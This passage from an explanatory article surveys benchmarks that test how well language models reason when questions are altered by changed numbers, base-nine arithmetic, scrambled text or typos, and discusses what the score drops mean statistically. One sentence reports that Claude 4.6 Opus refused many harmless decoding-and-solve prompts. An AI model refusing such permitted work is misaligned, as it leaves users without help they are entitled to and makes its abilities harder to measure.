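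| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends version |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.3% |

The last model solved nearly three quarters of the competition problems and almost none of the questions about friends. Competition scores did not predict whether a model could solve a much easier problem. For most of the reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, accuracy still depended strongly on the numbers in the question.

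Reasoning nevertheless helped. The largest conventional models averaged well below 20 per cent across the friends version and two harder problems, while most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters averaged between 30 and 60 per cent. Some of these had learned to reason from a small number of written examples unrelated to the Alice problem, so the improvement carried over from other material. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 per cent with only weak fluctuations, but Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two had seen similar problems in training. All the models in this comparison are now well behind the leading ones.

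### Changed numbers and changed rules

Two earlier studies made this kind of test popular. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, into templates and filled them with new details. Accuracy dropped, and many readers took this as evidence that models do not reason.

The evidence was weak for the stronger models. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that GPT-4o and even Llama 3 8B handled the altered problems well. Small drops are also hard to interpret. If a model solves 90 per cent of such problems on average, its score on a set of 100 will have a standard deviation of three percentage points from chance alone, so chance could easily explain a score of 86 on one set and 92 on another. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a wrong answer may come from a miscalculation rather than a failure to understand the problem.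 The Alice test largely avoids both difficulties because it uses very small numbers and produces very large swings in scores.

Wu and colleagues (2023) kept the form of the question but changed the rule. One of their tasks was addition in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and we carry when a column's sum reaches nine. To add 27 and 62 in base nine, we add 7 and 2 to get nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is again nine, so the answer is 100. Base-ten addition gives 89, which is not a valid number in base nine.

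GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse at arithmetic in base nine than in base ten, though they did not fail completely. Someone who understands carrying needs to change only one number in the procedure to work in base nine, so the result suggests that much of the models' skill was specific to base ten. It is weak evidence about current models, which can write out each column or run a program.

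### Scrambled text and typing errors

Tests from 2026 use newer models and keep the problem itself the same. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 reversible changes to the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Some reverse the letters of every word, so that "prime number" becomes "emirp rebmun". Others write the text along the edge of a rectangle, insert "not not" before adjectives, or alternate the words of two problems. The prompt always explains the change and tells the model to undo it before solving the problem.

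GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped with the altered prompts. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of them, which lowers its score but doesn't show whether it could have solved them. The five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did much worse. Averaged over the changes, their accuracy fell by up to 54 per cent, and some changes caused complete failure.

Much of this difficulty comes from reading the problem. Reversed words split into unfamiliar tokens, and the model has to restore a long text character by character before it can start on the mathematics. Answers that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens also counted as wrong. In a second experiment that required no decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models became less accurate as more problems came before it, so their earlier reasoning interfered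 with later problems even when the text was readable. The recursive models described earlier have an advantage for a similar reason, since they solve each subproblem in an empty context.

Ordinary typing errors are closer to what users write. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from several standard benchmarks without changing the right answers. For each group of changes, the table shows the percentage-point drop in accuracy from the most harmful change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

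| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Added material, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing changes more of a question's wording than a typo does, yet it had little effect on most of the models. If they had merely memorised the benchmark questions, paraphrasing should have lowered their scores more. The results are consistent with typos lowering scores by making the text harder to read, but they aren't conclusive, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have turned awkward questions into the kind of language that models handle best.

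The way these drops are calculated also exaggerates them somewhat. Suppose five changes have no real effect, but chance shifts each measured score by a standard deviation of one point. The lowest of the five scores would still average about 1.2 points below the true score. Drops of one or two points may therefore mean little, but the drops of six to nine points for changed words are probably too large to be due to chance.

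Romanou and colleagues also separate hard questions from unstable answers. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of *Y* splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ reflects differences between questions, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ reflects how a model's result on the same question changes across its versions. A question adds nothing to $V_{\text{prompt}}$ if the model gets every version right, and adds the most if it gets half of them right. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

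These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. A model that answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, whatever its wording, could also get some versions right and others wrong. Repeating the unchanged question would show how much of the variation is due to this inconsistency rather than the wording.

Written reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall but only slightly less sensitive to changed words. The most harmful word changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.8 points without written reasoning and 2.4 points with it. GPT-5 was tested at its minimal reasoning setting, so its results probably understate how well it can perform when words are changed.

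### Repeated attempts and human scores

A stricter test would count a question as solved only if the model answered every repeat and every close variant correctly. A model that scored 97 per cent on single tries might score 86 per cent under this rule.

The lower figure could arise even if the variants were no harder. If the model got each attempt right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get five in a row right about 86 per cent of the time.

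So occasional slips could cause a drop this large even if changing the question had no effect. Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, which would make the drop from slips alone smaller. Comparing identical repeats with altered versions would show how much the changes contribute to the drop.

Few studies report human scores on the same altered questions, so it is hard to compare models with people. Nezhurina and colleagues judge that adults, and arguably children, can easily solve the Alice problem, and Golikov and colleagues call their changes trivial for someone with pen and paper. In *Brittlebench*, three people checked whether some of the altered questions still contained the information needed to answer them, but they did not answer them under the same conditions as the models. Rabe and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Shin and Kaneko in 2024, in which language models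 did worse than people on spelling tasks. Typing errors and scrambled words also slow human readers down, so a drop in a model's accuracy on such text does not by itself show that people have a more general method.
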